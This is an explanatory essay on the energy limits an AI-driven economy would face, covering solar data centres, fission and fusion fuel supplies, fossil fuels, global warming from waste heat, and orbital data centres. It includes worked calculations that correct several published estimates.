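Handmer described a solar-powered data centre to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *China is killing the US on energy*, Patel introduces him as the head of Terraform Industries, which makes fuel from solar electricity and so has an interest in cheap solar power.

In Texas, panels produce about 25% of their peak power on average, so a steady megawatt needs at least 4 MW of panels. Handmer multiplies this by 2.5 to cover winter and keep the computers running 99.99% of the time, which makes 10 MW of panels on 10 acres. He adds 24 hours of battery storage, or six truckloads of Tesla Megapacks. The site delivers 25 W per square metre, almost the same as Binder's very different system with storage and a long power line.

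Handmer doesn't give a price for the batteries. The table assumes $125 per kilowatt-hour installed, 7% interest, and lifetimes of 25 years for panels and 15 for batteries. It leaves out land and maintenance.

| Installed price of panels | Panels, per steady megawatt | Batteries | Cost of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per watt (typical in the US) | $10 million | $3 million | 14 cents per kWh |
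| $0.30 per watt (Handmer's figure for the cheapest in 2023) | $3 million | $3 million | 7 cents |
| $0.03 per watt (Handmer's forecast for 2038) | $0.3 million | $3 million | 4 cents |

Solar panels now sell for about 8 cents per watt without tariffs, so most of the price of a solar installation in the United States comes from labor and other non-panel costs. Robots could lower those costs considerably. Once panels are cheap, the price of solar power depends mainly on batteries.

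At the middle price, building 100 TW would cost $600 trillion, about five years of the world's present economic output. The world could not afford that today, but an economy several times larger could. Storing a day's output from 100 TW would take 2,400 TWh of batteries. At roughly 0.1 kg of lithium per kilowatt-hour, they would need 240 million tonnes of lithium, while the world's known resources are about 115 million tonnes. The batteries would therefore have to be made from other materials, such as iron or sodium.

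### The argument over solar data centres

Handmer starts from the point made earlier that AI companies care far more about getting power soon than about its price. He expects gas to run into shortages first. He says buyers have already reserved nearly all the gas turbines that manufacturers can deliver before 2030. Banks are reluctant to finance new turbine factories that need 20 years of sales to pay off, because solar power and batteries may undercut gas by then. A solar site needs no gas pipeline or grid connection, only an optical fibre to carry data. Handmer predicted that most data centres breaking ground in 2027 would run mainly on solar power.

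Patel objected mainly that companies with their own money at stake were choosing gas, even for sites that would not open for years. Gas supplied 43% of the electricity used by American data centres. Patel also doubted that turbine makers would remain reluctant to expand, since memory-chip makers had been equally reluctant to expand for AI and then did so. Handmer replied that the highest bidders could still get turbines, but that outbidding others would stop working as demand grew.

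Land and labour are more serious obstacles. A five-gigawatt site would cover 50,000 acres, or 200 square kilometres. Handmer estimates that the land would account for about 0.1% of the project's cost, while the chips would cost $250 billion, but he agrees that assembling the land and getting permits is "kind of a nightmare". Patel thought the work might take 30,000 people in a desert, though robots could do it in an automated economy.

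Handmer also plays down the seasons when he says solar data centres could work in Europe. They plausibly could in Spain, but panels in northern Europe produce several times more electricity in June than in December, and batteries that hold one day's supply can't make up for a month of weak sunlight.

Backup generators would solve much of the winter problem. Patel cites an estimate by the blogger Austin Vernon that generators supplying 10% of the power in winter could cut the number of panels by 60%, which would take Handmer's 10 acres per megawatt back down to four. This makes sense for one data centre, but a 100 TW economy would need 10 TW from generators during the winter, nearly three times the world's present electricity generation. Perhaps the fuel could be made with surplus solar power in summer.

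### Fission

Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's uranium resources at 10.7 million tonnes and annual use at 59,000 tonnes, which is enough for 181 years at the present rate. Today's reactors generate only 0.32 TW, so the uranium would yield about 59 terawatt-years of electricity, and a 100 TW fleet would use it up in seven months.

Ordinary reactors get most of their energy from uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. A breeder reactor uses spare neutrons to turn the other 99.3% into plutonium, which is also a fuel. A common estimate is that breeders extract 60 times as much energy per tonne of natural uranium as ordinary reactors. Seawater contains about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, 420 times the resources on land.

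| Source of uranium | At 1 TW | At 10 TW | At 100 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, ordinary reactors | 59 years | 6 years | 7 months |
| Land, breeders | 3,500 years | 350 years | 35 years |
| Seawater, ordinary reactors | 25,000 years | 2,500 years | 250 years |
| Seawater, breeders | 1.5 million years | 150,000 years | 15,000 years |

The seawater rows are theoretical. A tonne of seawater contains only about 3 milligrams of uranium, and experiments at sea have collected kilograms at most. Fuelling 100 TW of ordinary reactors would mean removing all the uranium from about 175 million cubic metres of water per second, roughly the flow of the largest ocean current. Breeders would need a sixtieth of that, still about 15 times the flow of the Amazon.

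Very few breeder reactors exist, and the two largest in operation are in Russia. A one-gigawatt breeder needs several tonnes of plutonium or uranium-235 to start, and usually takes ten years or more to produce enough surplus fuel to start another. If each needed five tonnes, the 76,000 tonnes of uranium-235 in known resources could start about 15 TW of breeders. Without uranium from seawater, the fleet could then double only about once a decade.

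Fission provides steady power and uses relatively little land. Reactors can run for about 90% of the year, and 100,000 one-gigawatt reactors would occupy perhaps 300,000 square kilometres, less than a tenth of the area solar power would need.

France, which had one of the fastest national building programmes, raised its nuclear output from 61 TWh in 1980 to 314 TWh in 1990, adding an average of 2.9 GW of output each year. If the whole world matched that per person, it would add about 0.4 TW a year. China's solar additions in 2025, scaled up in the same way, come to about 0.3 TW a year. Both countries show that a determined government can build much faster than the world does now, but reaching 100 TW at either pace would take at least two centuries.

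Reactors now take longer to build in most of the West. Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years, from 2007 to 2024, while Chinese builders usually take five or six. Two reactors at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, cost over $30 billion for 2.2 GW, or about $15 per watt, while Chinese reactors cost around $3 per watt. At the Chinese price, nuclear power needs less investment per steady megawatt than Handmer's solar design with panels at 30 cents per watt.

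Construction time would matter more than cost in a fast-growing economy. If the reactor fleet doubled every 2.2 years and each reactor took six years to build, more than five times as many reactors would have to be under construction as in operation. Binder prefers solar power mainly for this reason, since it starts producing as soon as the first panels are connected.

### Fusion

The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces helium and a fast neutron, which carries about 80% of the energy. A power plant would catch the neutrons in a surrounding blanket and use the heat to make electricity.

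Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium decays with a half-life of 12 years, so almost none exists in nature. Civilian stocks are only a few tens of kilograms, and a one-gigawatt fusion plant would burn about 140 kg a year. The plant would have to breed its own tritium from lithium in the blanket around the plasma, where a neutron can split a lithium-6 atom into helium and tritium.

Each fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron, which can make only one new tritium atom. Some neutrons escape or hit other materials, so the blanket that breeds tritium needs a metal such as beryllium or lead, which releases two neutrons when a fast one strikes it. The ratio of tritium made to tritium burned limits how quickly fusion could spread. If a new plant needs 10 kg of tritium to start, a ratio of 1.1 would give each existing plant a spare 14 kg a year, enough to start another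 in about nine months. At 1.02, it would take three and a half years. Nobody has yet run a power plant's breeding blanket, so the achievable ratio is uncertain.

Lithium would be the first fuel to run out. If fusion plants used all the lithium-6 in the world's 115 million tonnes of lithium and turned 40% of the heat into electricity, they could supply 100 TW of electricity for about 350 years. The remaining lithium would still work in batteries. Seawater contains about 2,000 times as much lithium as those 115 million tonnes.

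Nachtrieb and Smith's much larger figure for fusion fuel, 15.8 trillion exajoules, is for plants that burn deuterium alone. That would supply 100 TW of heat for five billion years, about as long as the Sun has left. But fusing deuterium with itself requires much harsher conditions than fusing it with tritium. If energy use grew by 3% a year, the deuterium would last only about 680 years, although waste heat would stop the growth long before then.

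Fusion experiments have produced energy only in short bursts. In April 2025 the National Ignition Facility in California released 8.6 megajoules from a fuel pellet hit with 2.1 megajoules of laser light. Firing the lasers takes around 300 megajoules from the grid, far more than the pellet released. JET, a magnetic machine in England that closed in 2023, produced 69 megajoules over about five seconds, less than it took to heat the fuel. The French machine WEST held a hot plasma for 22 minutes in February 2025, but it used no tritium and produced no useful energy.

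By late 2026 no fusion machine had supplied electricity to a grid. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, plans to begin using deuterium and tritium in 2039. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, has aimed to start its SPARC machine in 2027. Neither will be a power plant. Advanced AI might speed up the research, but there is no record of fusion plant construction from which to estimate how fast fusion could grow.

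### Fossil fuels

Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy now, and plants that burn them can run at any hour. As the growth rates given earlier show, an automated economy could at first grow faster on fossil fuels than on solar power with batteries.

Oil would run short first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that about 500 billion of the 1,572 billion barrels extracted so far went into building the factories, roads and machines that exist today, and that the rest went on uses such as driving and heating. An economy four times as large needs three more sets of the same equipment. At 500 billion barrels each, these would take all of the 1,500 billion barrels that Binder counts as recoverable, so he concludes that building such an economy would largely exhaust the world's oil.

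The limit is less firm than it sounds. Nachtrieb and Smith use an IEA figure of 6,160 billion barrels, four times as high, probably because it includes heavy oil and oil shale that are expensive to extract. One reader also pointed out that companies already make oil from coal and gas. Binder agreed that substitutes are plentiful and said his limit applies only to present methods.

Coal resources are far larger, at 578,000 EJ. They could supply 100 TW of heat for about 180 years, but only if energy use stopped growing. If energy use doubled every 2.2 years from today's 20 TW, all the world's coal, oil and gas together would last 18 years.

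Climate damage would come much sooner. Getting 100 TW of heat from coal would release about 300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, eight times present emissions. Six years of this would equal all the carbon dioxide people have released from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution.

Using coal power to build solar plants would take far less coal. At the 1.6-year payback time given earlier, 10 TW of today's solar plants would take 16 terawatt-years of electricity to build. Generating all of that electricity from coal would use about 0.3% of the world's coal and release roughly four years' worth of present emissions. The finished plants could then power the construction of more.

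## At what point would waste heat limit energy use on Earth?

Waste heat would become a serious climate problem at around 1,000 TW, 50 times what the world uses now. If that much came from fuels or reactors, it would warm the Earth by about 1.5°C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. Solar power could supply more energy for the same warming, especially if the panels covered dark ground. An AI workforce the size of the human one, using 2 TW, would warm the Earth by only about 0.003°C.

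### The heat balance

The Earth loses heat by radiating it to space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at temperature $T$ radiates $\sigma T^4$ watts per square metre, where $\sigma$ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and $T$ is in kelvin.

Sunlight delivers 1,360 W to each square metre that faces the Sun, or 340 W averaged over the whole globe. The Earth reflects 30% of this, a share called its albedo, and absorbs the other 238 W. The surface, at an average of 288 K (15°C), radiates 390 W per square metre, but greenhouse gases let only about 61% of that escape. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add human heat to this balance:

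$$\frac{S}{4}(1-A) + Q = \tau\sigma T^4$$

$S$ is the sunlight, $A$ the albedo, $Q$ the human heat per square metre and $\tau$ the fraction of radiation that escapes. Solving for the warming gives

$$\Delta T = 288\left[\left(1+\frac{Q}{238}\right)^{1/4}-1\right]$$

For small amounts of heat, this comes to 0.3°C for each extra watt per square metre.

The formula leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water. A common estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 W per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by 3°C, or 0.75°C for each watt per square metre. The table assumes that waste heat sets off the same feedbacks.

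The Earth's surface area is 510 million square kilometres, so 20 TW of waste heat adds 0.04 W per square metre and a petawatt adds about 2 W.

| Heat released | Per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (now) | 0.04 W | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 100 TW | 0.2 W | 0.06°C | 0.15°C |
| 1,000 TW (1 PW) | 2 W | 0.6°C | 1.5°C |
| 10,000 TW (10 PW) | 20 W | 5.8°C | about 15°C |

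The last figure is very rough, because feedbacks may not stay constant over such a large change. Even the lower value in that row would be disastrous. Forethought's 10¹⁴ robots, discussed earlier, would use 10,000 TW.

Greenhouse gases from human activity now trap 2.7 W per square metre, according to a study that Balbi and Lingam cite. Carbon dioxide accounts for roughly 2.2 W of that, over 50 times the effect of present waste heat. Waste heat would have to reach about 1,100 TW to match the effect of carbon dioxide.

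Including climate feedbacks, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by 2°C at 1,360 TW, just over six doublings of today's energy use. The world has already warmed by at least 1.2°C, so 540 TW would bring the total to 2°C even if greenhouse gases caused no further warming. The oceans take decades to warm fully, so an economy that doubled its energy use every few years could pass these power levels long before the full warming occurred.

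### Which energy sources add heat?

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the part that does useful work. A lorry's motion becomes heat in its brakes, its tyres and the surrounding air. Metal production is a partial exception. Of the 54 megajoules that a smelter uses to make a kilogram of aluminium, about 29 stay in the metal until it corrodes.

Fossil fuels, fission and fusion add heat to the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Power stations that run on heat release about three joules for every joule of electricity they deliver. Power beamed down from solar panels in space adds heat too, because the sunlight they collect would have missed the Earth.

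With coal, the carbon dioxide soon warms the Earth more than the heat does. Burning coal to produce 100 TW of heat directly adds 0.2 W per square metre. If half the resulting 300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year stays in the air, each year's emissions trap roughly another 0.2 W per square metre. After ten years, the accumulated carbon dioxide would add about ten times as much warming as the heat from burning.

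The energy that wind turbines and dams take from air and water would have turned into heat anyway. Solar panels can add heat, because a dark panel absorbs light that the ground beneath it would have reflected. Zhu and Zhu (2026) overlook this in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, where they call solar power "thermodynamically safe" on the grounds that sunlight would have turned into heat anyway.

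Suppose a panel reflects 10% of sunlight, desert sand 35% and dark soil 15%. At a site that receives 200 W per square metre, the panel absorbs 180 W and the sand would have absorbed 130 W, so the panel adds 50 W of heat. It delivers 40 W of electricity, using the figure given earlier for Binder's film. The heat added per joule of electricity is therefore

$$\frac{200 \times (0.35-0.10)}{40} = 1.25 \text{ joules over sand}$$

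$$\frac{200 \times (0.15-0.10)}{40} = 0.25 \text{ joules over dark soil}$$

Using the electricity adds no further heat, because the 180 W already includes it. Both results are slightly too high, since clouds and air stop some reflected light from reaching space.

| Source of 1 TW of electricity | Heat added | Electricity that would warm the Earth by 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Coal or fission, 33% efficient | 3 TW | 450 TW (ignoring carbon dioxide) |
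| Fusion, 40% efficient | 2.5 TW | 540 TW |
| Beamed from space, 85% of the beam converted | 1.2 TW | 1,200 TW |
| Solar panels over sand | 1.25 TW | 1,100 TW |
| Solar panels over dark soil | 0.25 TW | 5,400 TW |

Solar panels in a bright desert therefore add about as much heat as power from space. Batteries and long power lines would increase the heat, because the system would need about 50% more panel area. More efficient panels would add less heat because they would cover less ground. Panels floating on the sea would add almost none, because open water is about as dark as they are.

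Solar film covering all land could generate at most about 5,400 TW, so land would limit solar power at about the same level as waste heat would. Balbi and Lingam consider a more extreme case, in which perfect panels that reflect nothing cover the whole planet. These panels would supply 173,000 TW and, by the formula above, warm the Earth by 27°C before any feedbacks.

The local effects are less predictable. Solar panels warm their surroundings in some places and cool them in others, according to studies that Balbi and Lingam cite.

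### Heat around dense clusters

Waste heat is well above the global average in the places where people use the most energy. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, using data compiled by climate scientist Mark Flanner, puts heat from non-renewable energy in 2005 at 0.028 W per square metre worldwide. It was 0.39 W over the continental United States and 0.68 W over western Europe, up to 40% of the local effect of carbon dioxide. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that such heat will warm whole continents by 0.4–0.9°C by 2100.

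Heat from a cluster of data centres is far more concentrated. If a 5-gigawatt site covered 10 square kilometres, it would release 500 W per square metre, two and a half times the average sunlight in a sunny desert. Wind would carry most of this heat away. If a wind of 3 metres per second mixed the heat through the lowest 500 metres of air, the air would be about 0.9°C warmer when it left the site. If the heat stayed within 100 metres of the ground at night, the same wind speed would leave the air over 4°C warmer, and a weaker wind would warm it more.

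A gas power station on the same site would add its own waste heat. If solar panels spread over 200 square kilometres supplied the electricity instead, the data centre would mostly move heat from the panels to the computers. Cooling towers and seawater can protect the neighbourhood, but they only shift the heat elsewhere on Earth.

### Early warnings

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, wrote in 1969 that the heat from human energy use would rival sunlight in under two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the rate of the time.

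The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson calculated that waste heat would warm the Earth within about 250 years, even without more greenhouse gases (reported in Venkataraman, 2009, *It's Not Just Greenhouse Gases, But Waste Heat as Well*). Balbi and Lingam summarise his longer projection as about 10°C of warming in 350 years. Under their formula, energy use would have to grow about 2% a year to cause that much warming. At 1% a year, the Earth would warm by only 0.3°C over the same period, before feedbacks. Chaisson's argument relied on energy use rising with the economy, according to In It for the Gold's *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008).

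Flanner added the waste heat from human energy use to a full climate model. In his simulations for 2100, this heat came to about 1.2 W per square metre in the United States and western Europe and warmed them by 0.44–0.54°C. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 0.36°C for the same heat. The comparison is an imperfect check on the formula, because the formula describes a whole planet and winds carry heat out of a region.

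In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy assumes that energy use grows 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, it would pass 1,000 TW in about 2200, and the oceans would reach boiling point in just over 400 years. Murphy uses this to show that extending the trend is absurd, and says it isn't a forecast. In an earlier post, *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011), he called his assumptions "deeply flawed".

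Murphy also overstates present waste heat relative to the climate imbalance by a factor of four. He gives waste heat as 0.1 W per square metre of the Earth's cross-section, but compares it with an imbalance of about 1 W per square metre of the whole surface, which has four times the area.

Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds short of boiling. Rapid warming of 6°C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and warming of 42°C could start a moist greenhouse effect, in which the planet gradually loses its water to space. Without feedbacks, reaching these thresholds would take about 10,000 TW and 88,000 TW of energy use. If energy use grew by 1% a year from its 1800 level, warming would reach 6°C after about 970 years, or after 490 years at 2%. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year, so the shorter time fits the past trend better.

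### Would the Earth boil in 67 years?

Nachtrieb and Smith reach a much earlier date by assuming that AI speeds up growth. If energy use starts at $D_0$ and grows at a continuous rate $r$, the time to reach a limit $D_{limit}$ is

$$t = \frac{k}{r} \qquad\text{where}\qquad k = \ln\frac{D_{limit}}{D_0}$$

The paper defines the "Kelvin Limit" as the point where waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. Its $k$ for this limit is 10, so at 15% growth a year, energy use would reach the limit in 10/0.15, or about 67 years.

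Their value of 10 requires a starting temperature of 255 K, which is what the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real 288 K, the heat needed to reach boiling is

$$238\left[\left(\frac{373}{288}\right)^4-1\right] \approx 430 \text{ W per square metre}$$

This is about 220,000 TW, or 11,000 times present energy use. The natural logarithm of 11,000 is 9.3, so the time falls to 62 years. Because the formula uses a logarithm, even large errors in the limit change the date only modestly.

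The choice of growth rate matters much more. The 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres alone, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all 633 EJ of world energy use. World energy use has grown by 2.1% a year since 1964. At that rate, boiling would be over 430 years away.

Boiling is also too high a threshold. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100°C, and concludes that 67 years is an upper bound. That conclusion holds only if all energy use grows by 15% a year.

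The next table corrects both problems. AI starts at 0.055 TW, the present use of all data centres, and the rest of the world's energy use grows by 2.1% a year. The 2°C limit is the 1,360 TW calculated above. The last column assumes 5% growth, slightly above the rate that the IEA's older base case implies for data centres in the early 2030s.

| What grows at the stated rate | Limit | At 15% a year | At 5% a year |
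|---|---|---|---|
| All energy use | Boiling | 62 years | 186 years |
| All energy use | 2°C of warming | 28 years | 84 years |
| Data centres only | Boiling | 101 years | 303 years |
| Data centres only | 2°C of warming | 67 years | 179 years |

By coincidence, the corrected calculation also gives 67 years. Starting from AI's small share adds about 39 years, and using the lower threshold subtracts about 34. This match does not support the original claim, because the corrected figure is the time to reach 2°C of warming rather than boiling oceans. Reaching that threshold would also require data centres to grow about 23,000-fold. At 5% growth, most of the heat in the last row comes from sources other than data centres.

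### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, claim that heat will breach a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years. They assume that the world is 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of warming and that it takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules to warm the climate by one degree. They then divide by the heat the Earth gains each year:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 4.76 \times 10^{23}}{2.19 \times 10^{22}} \approx 6.5 \text{ years}$$

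Zhu and Zhu's countdown comes from dividing by the Earth's entire energy imbalance, the gap between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates, which they put at 1.36 W per square metre. They call this "un-emitted waste heat", but nearly all of it is energy from sunlight that the Earth hasn't yet radiated back, mainly because of greenhouse gases. All human energy use amounts to about 3% of the imbalance, and data centres to less than 0.01%.

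Waste heat from human energy use alone would take about 225 years to bring warming to 1.5°C, even if none of it escaped to space. Heat from data centres alone would take about 80,000 years. The paper's figure of 6.5 years is its baseline without AI, so it is a rough estimate of when greenhouse warming will reach 1.5°C.

It is probably too early even for that. Their figures imply warming of 0.46°C per decade, about twice the recent rate. They also assume that ecosystems collapse irreversibly at 1.5°C. Governments chose 1.5°C as a target because risks rise with temperature, and there is no good evidence of a single worldwide collapse at exactly that level.

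Zhu and Zhu add that uncontrolled AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. By their equation, this would require AI to release an average of 200 to 430 TW of extra heat, starting now, which is 10 to 20 times the world's total energy use.

### Does growth have to continue?

All the long-range dates depend on uninterrupted exponential growth. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list several things that could slow the growth of AI's energy use, including higher electricity prices, better chips and a shortage of human-written text to train on. Murphy thinks energy use will stop growing before waste heat becomes a real concern.

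The economist Noah Smith replied to Murphy that economists use "long-term" growth to mean a trend over a few decades, not a prediction for the next 400 years. He also argued that an economy can grow without using more energy, for instance if people spend more on virtual worlds.

Murphy doubts that the economy can keep growing indefinitely after energy use stops growing. If physical goods are half the economy at that point and total output still rises tenfold each century, their share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would then be almost free, and Murphy thinks someone could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. Smith replies that air is essential and free, yet nobody buys up the supply. The comparison is weak because there is more air than anyone wants, while energy under a heat limit would be scarce. Energy's share of spending would therefore probably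 rise.

Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, find that past rates of productivity growth could support growth in population and the economy totalling 1.2% a year. According to Malani's summary, waste heat in their economic model either never limits growth or does so within a few hundred years, depending on which plausible inputs are used.

*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) models an economy that is damaged by its own waste heat. In the long run, this economy can grow only as fast as technology reduces the heat released per unit of output. The 1–2°C of warming that the paper projects by 2100 looks far too high. If waste heat grew by 1.5% a year from its present level, it would reach only 0.13 W per square metre by then, enough for about 0.1°C of warming.

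An automated economy could reach the limit sooner. If energy use doubled every 2.2 years, the six doublings to 1,360 TW would take about 13 years, so growth would not have to last for centuries to get there. The energy industry would still have to build all that supply, and governments could cap energy use before then. But reactor owners would have little reason to stop expanding on their own, because the owner of a new reactor gets all of its electricity and suffers only a tiny share of the warming.

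Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes for a civilisation whose energy use grows exponentially. It can overheat its planet, stop growing, or move its energy use into space. They also mention reflecting more sunlight with particles in the air or shades in orbit. Offsetting 1 PW of waste heat would require cutting the sunlight the Earth absorbs by 0.8%. Offsetting 10 PW would require an 8% cut, which would also leave less light for crops and solar panels.

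## Could moving computers into space avoid the limits on Earth?

Computers in orbit could run on sunlight that would otherwise miss the Earth, and they would take up no land. In low orbit, though, they would still warm the planet about as much as solar panels in a bright desert. Launch prices, now at least $1,500 per kilogram, would also have to fall to between $140 and $730 before launching power capacity cost as little as buying electricity on the ground. By the end of 2026, only a few test satellites had flown. The largest plan, for a million satellites, would supply power equal to less than 1% of the world's current energy use.

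Computing is easier to move to space than other work because radio or laser beams can carry the results back to Earth. Steelworks and the robots that build houses would have to stay on the ground, so orbit can meet only part of an automated economy's energy demand.

### Sunlight and heat in low orbit

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, Google's research into data centres made of solar-powered satellites. The satellites would fly 650 km up in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps them in sunlight nearly all the time. Sunlight there delivers 1,361 W per square metre, almost seven times the day-and-night average at a sunny site on the ground. Panels that are 22% efficient, with cells covering 90% of their area, would produce about 270 W per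 square metre, so a gigawatt would take 3.7 square kilometres of panels. By comparison, Handmer's solar data centre in Texas would need 40 square kilometres of land.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the dawn-dusk band to have room for terawatts of computing. That could cover the 0.1 to 2 TW estimated earlier for an AI workforce, but not the hundreds of terawatts that a fast-growing economy might use.

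Low orbit doesn't remove the waste heat either. A panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight takes in about 4.5 joules for every joule of electricity, and the satellite eventually radiates all of it as heat. For a satellite 650 km up, the Earth fills so much of the sky that about a quarter of this heat lands on it. Each joule of electricity therefore adds about 1.1 joules of heat to the Earth, close to the 1.25 joules for panels over desert sand. Satellites 36,000 km up would send less than 1% of their heat to the Earth, but launching them requires more fuel, and a signal takes a quarter of a second to go up and back.

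### How large a radiator?

On the ground, air or water carries heat away from the chips. In a vacuum, heat can leave only as radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of radiator surface gets rid of

$$q = \epsilon\sigma T^4 - q_E$$

where $\epsilon$ is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, about 0.9 for a good coating, and $q_E$ is the heat it absorbs from the Earth, about 50 W per square metre in this orbit. At 330 K (57°C),

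$$q = 0.9 \times 5.67 \times 10^{-8} \times 330^4 - 50 \approx 555 \text{ W per square metre}$$

Getting rid of 1 GW takes 1.8 square kilometres of surface, or a 0.9 square kilometre sheet that radiates from both sides.

| Radiator temperature | Heat removed per square metre of surface | Two-sided radiator for 1 GW | Compared with solar panel area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 360 W | 1.4 km² | 37% |
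| 330 K (57°C) | 555 W | 0.9 km² | 24% |
| 400 K (127°C) | 1,260 W | 0.4 km² | 11% |

Most chips can't run at 127°C. A heat pump could keep the chips cool and the radiator hot, but even a perfect one would use 0.21 joules of electricity for every joule it moved from 330 K to 400 K. The pump would save about 0.4 square kilometres of radiator but need another 0.8 square kilometres of solar panels.

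Cooling therefore doesn't rule out orbital data centres. Urbain (2025), in *Eyes turn to space to feed power-hungry data centers*, reports advocates' claim that data centres are easier to cool in space. Orbital data centres would use very little water, but their cooling equipment is harder to build because it has to carry heat from small chips to radiators many metres across, through pipes that are hard to repair.

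*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting the solar cells, computers and radiator in the same panel, so that heat has less distance to travel. In principle, such a panel needs no separate radiator. With both faces radiating all the energy it absorbs from sunlight, the panel would average about 65°C, though the chips would be hotter.

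### Radiation, repairs and communication

Radiation wears chips out and flips bits. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested one of Google's AI chips, a TPU, in a proton beam. They estimate that a chip behind 10 mm of aluminium would absorb 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) over five years in orbit. The memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, but the accumulated dose caused no permanent failures up to 15,000 rads.

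Undetected errors appeared about once every 17 rads of radiation, or nine times a year for each chip in orbit. If a chip gave one answer per second, these errors would affect only about one answer in three million. But a training run on 10,000 chips would have an error every six minutes, and each one could corrupt the model unless software caught it.

Technicians replace failed chips on Earth, but in orbit the simplest solution is to launch spares. If 5% of working chips failed each year, 23% of the original chips would have failed after five years.

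Training also needs very fast connections between chips. Google's design calls for links of about 10 terabits per second, so its satellites would fly only 100 to 200 metres from their neighbours, in clusters of 81. A laboratory test reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction. Links to the ground are slower. NASA's record-setting laser link reached 0.2 terabits per second in 2023, which is plenty for chatbots because they send little data. Relaying a message from a dawn-dusk orbit to a city at midday would add about 40 milliseconds each way.

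### What would launches have to cost?

If a kilowatt of power costs $c$ dollars a year on the ground, and a satellite lasts $L$ years and weighs $m$ kilograms per kilowatt, launching the satellite costs as much as buying the electricity when the price per kilogram is

$$p = \frac{cL}{m}$$

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put American data centres' power costs at $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year, including cooling. They estimate weight from SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. The v2 mini weighs 575 kg and has panels they estimate at 28 kW, or 20.5 kg per kilowatt. The infrastructure company Introl reports that SpaceX, in its plan for orbital data centres, projects 100 GW of computing from a million tonnes of satellites, or only 10 kg per kilowatt.

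| Satellite, lasting five years | Mass per kilowatt | Break-even launch price, cheap ground power | Break-even launch price, expensive ground power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's planned data centres | 10 kg | $285 per kg | $1,500 per kg |
| Starlink v2 mini | 20.5 kg | $140 | $730 |
| Starlink v1 | 37 kg | $77 | $400 |
| OneWeb, another internet satellite | 188 kg | $15 | $80 |

Launches now cost $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google's researchers think the price could fall to $200 by about 2035. SpaceX's price has dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. If that trend continued from a starting point of $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes, the price would reach $200 after nearly ten more doublings, at a total of 370,000 tonnes. That is about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket.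 This estimate depends heavily on the starting point, and the trend comes from rockets other than Starship. A separate calculation from Starship's planned specifications gives a cost to SpaceX of $60 per kilogram if each part flies ten times.

The break-even price makes orbit look cheaper than it is because it leaves out the cost of building the satellite, while the price of ground electricity already includes the cost of the power station. For a 28 kW satellite to match ground power over five years, building and launching it would have to cost between $80,000 and $420,000, excluding the computers. Not having to pay for land and buildings would make up part of the difference.

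Companies in a hurry might pay more. At $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of Starlink-type satellites would cost $4.1 billion, less than the $7 billion wasted when a finished one-gigawatt data centre stands idle for a year. At $1,500 per kilogram, the launch would cost $31 billion.

Launching also takes energy. Google's researchers expect propellant to cost about $8 per kilogram of cargo. At the fuel prices they use, that buys roughly 5.6 kg of methane, which holds 280 megajoules, and the oxygen to burn it. A Starlink-type satellite would take about two months to generate as much energy as its launch used. Binder's whole ground-based solar power system, including batteries and a long power line, would take ten days to generate the energy that went into it.

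### What has flown, and what is only planned

The start-up Starcloud launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with one NVIDIA chip in November 2025 and ran the chip successfully. Google launched its first Suncatcher satellite on 1 October 2026. It carries four TPUs but can run only one at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). Google's Gemma 4 model wrote a haiku on the satellite. Google plans to launch two satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them.

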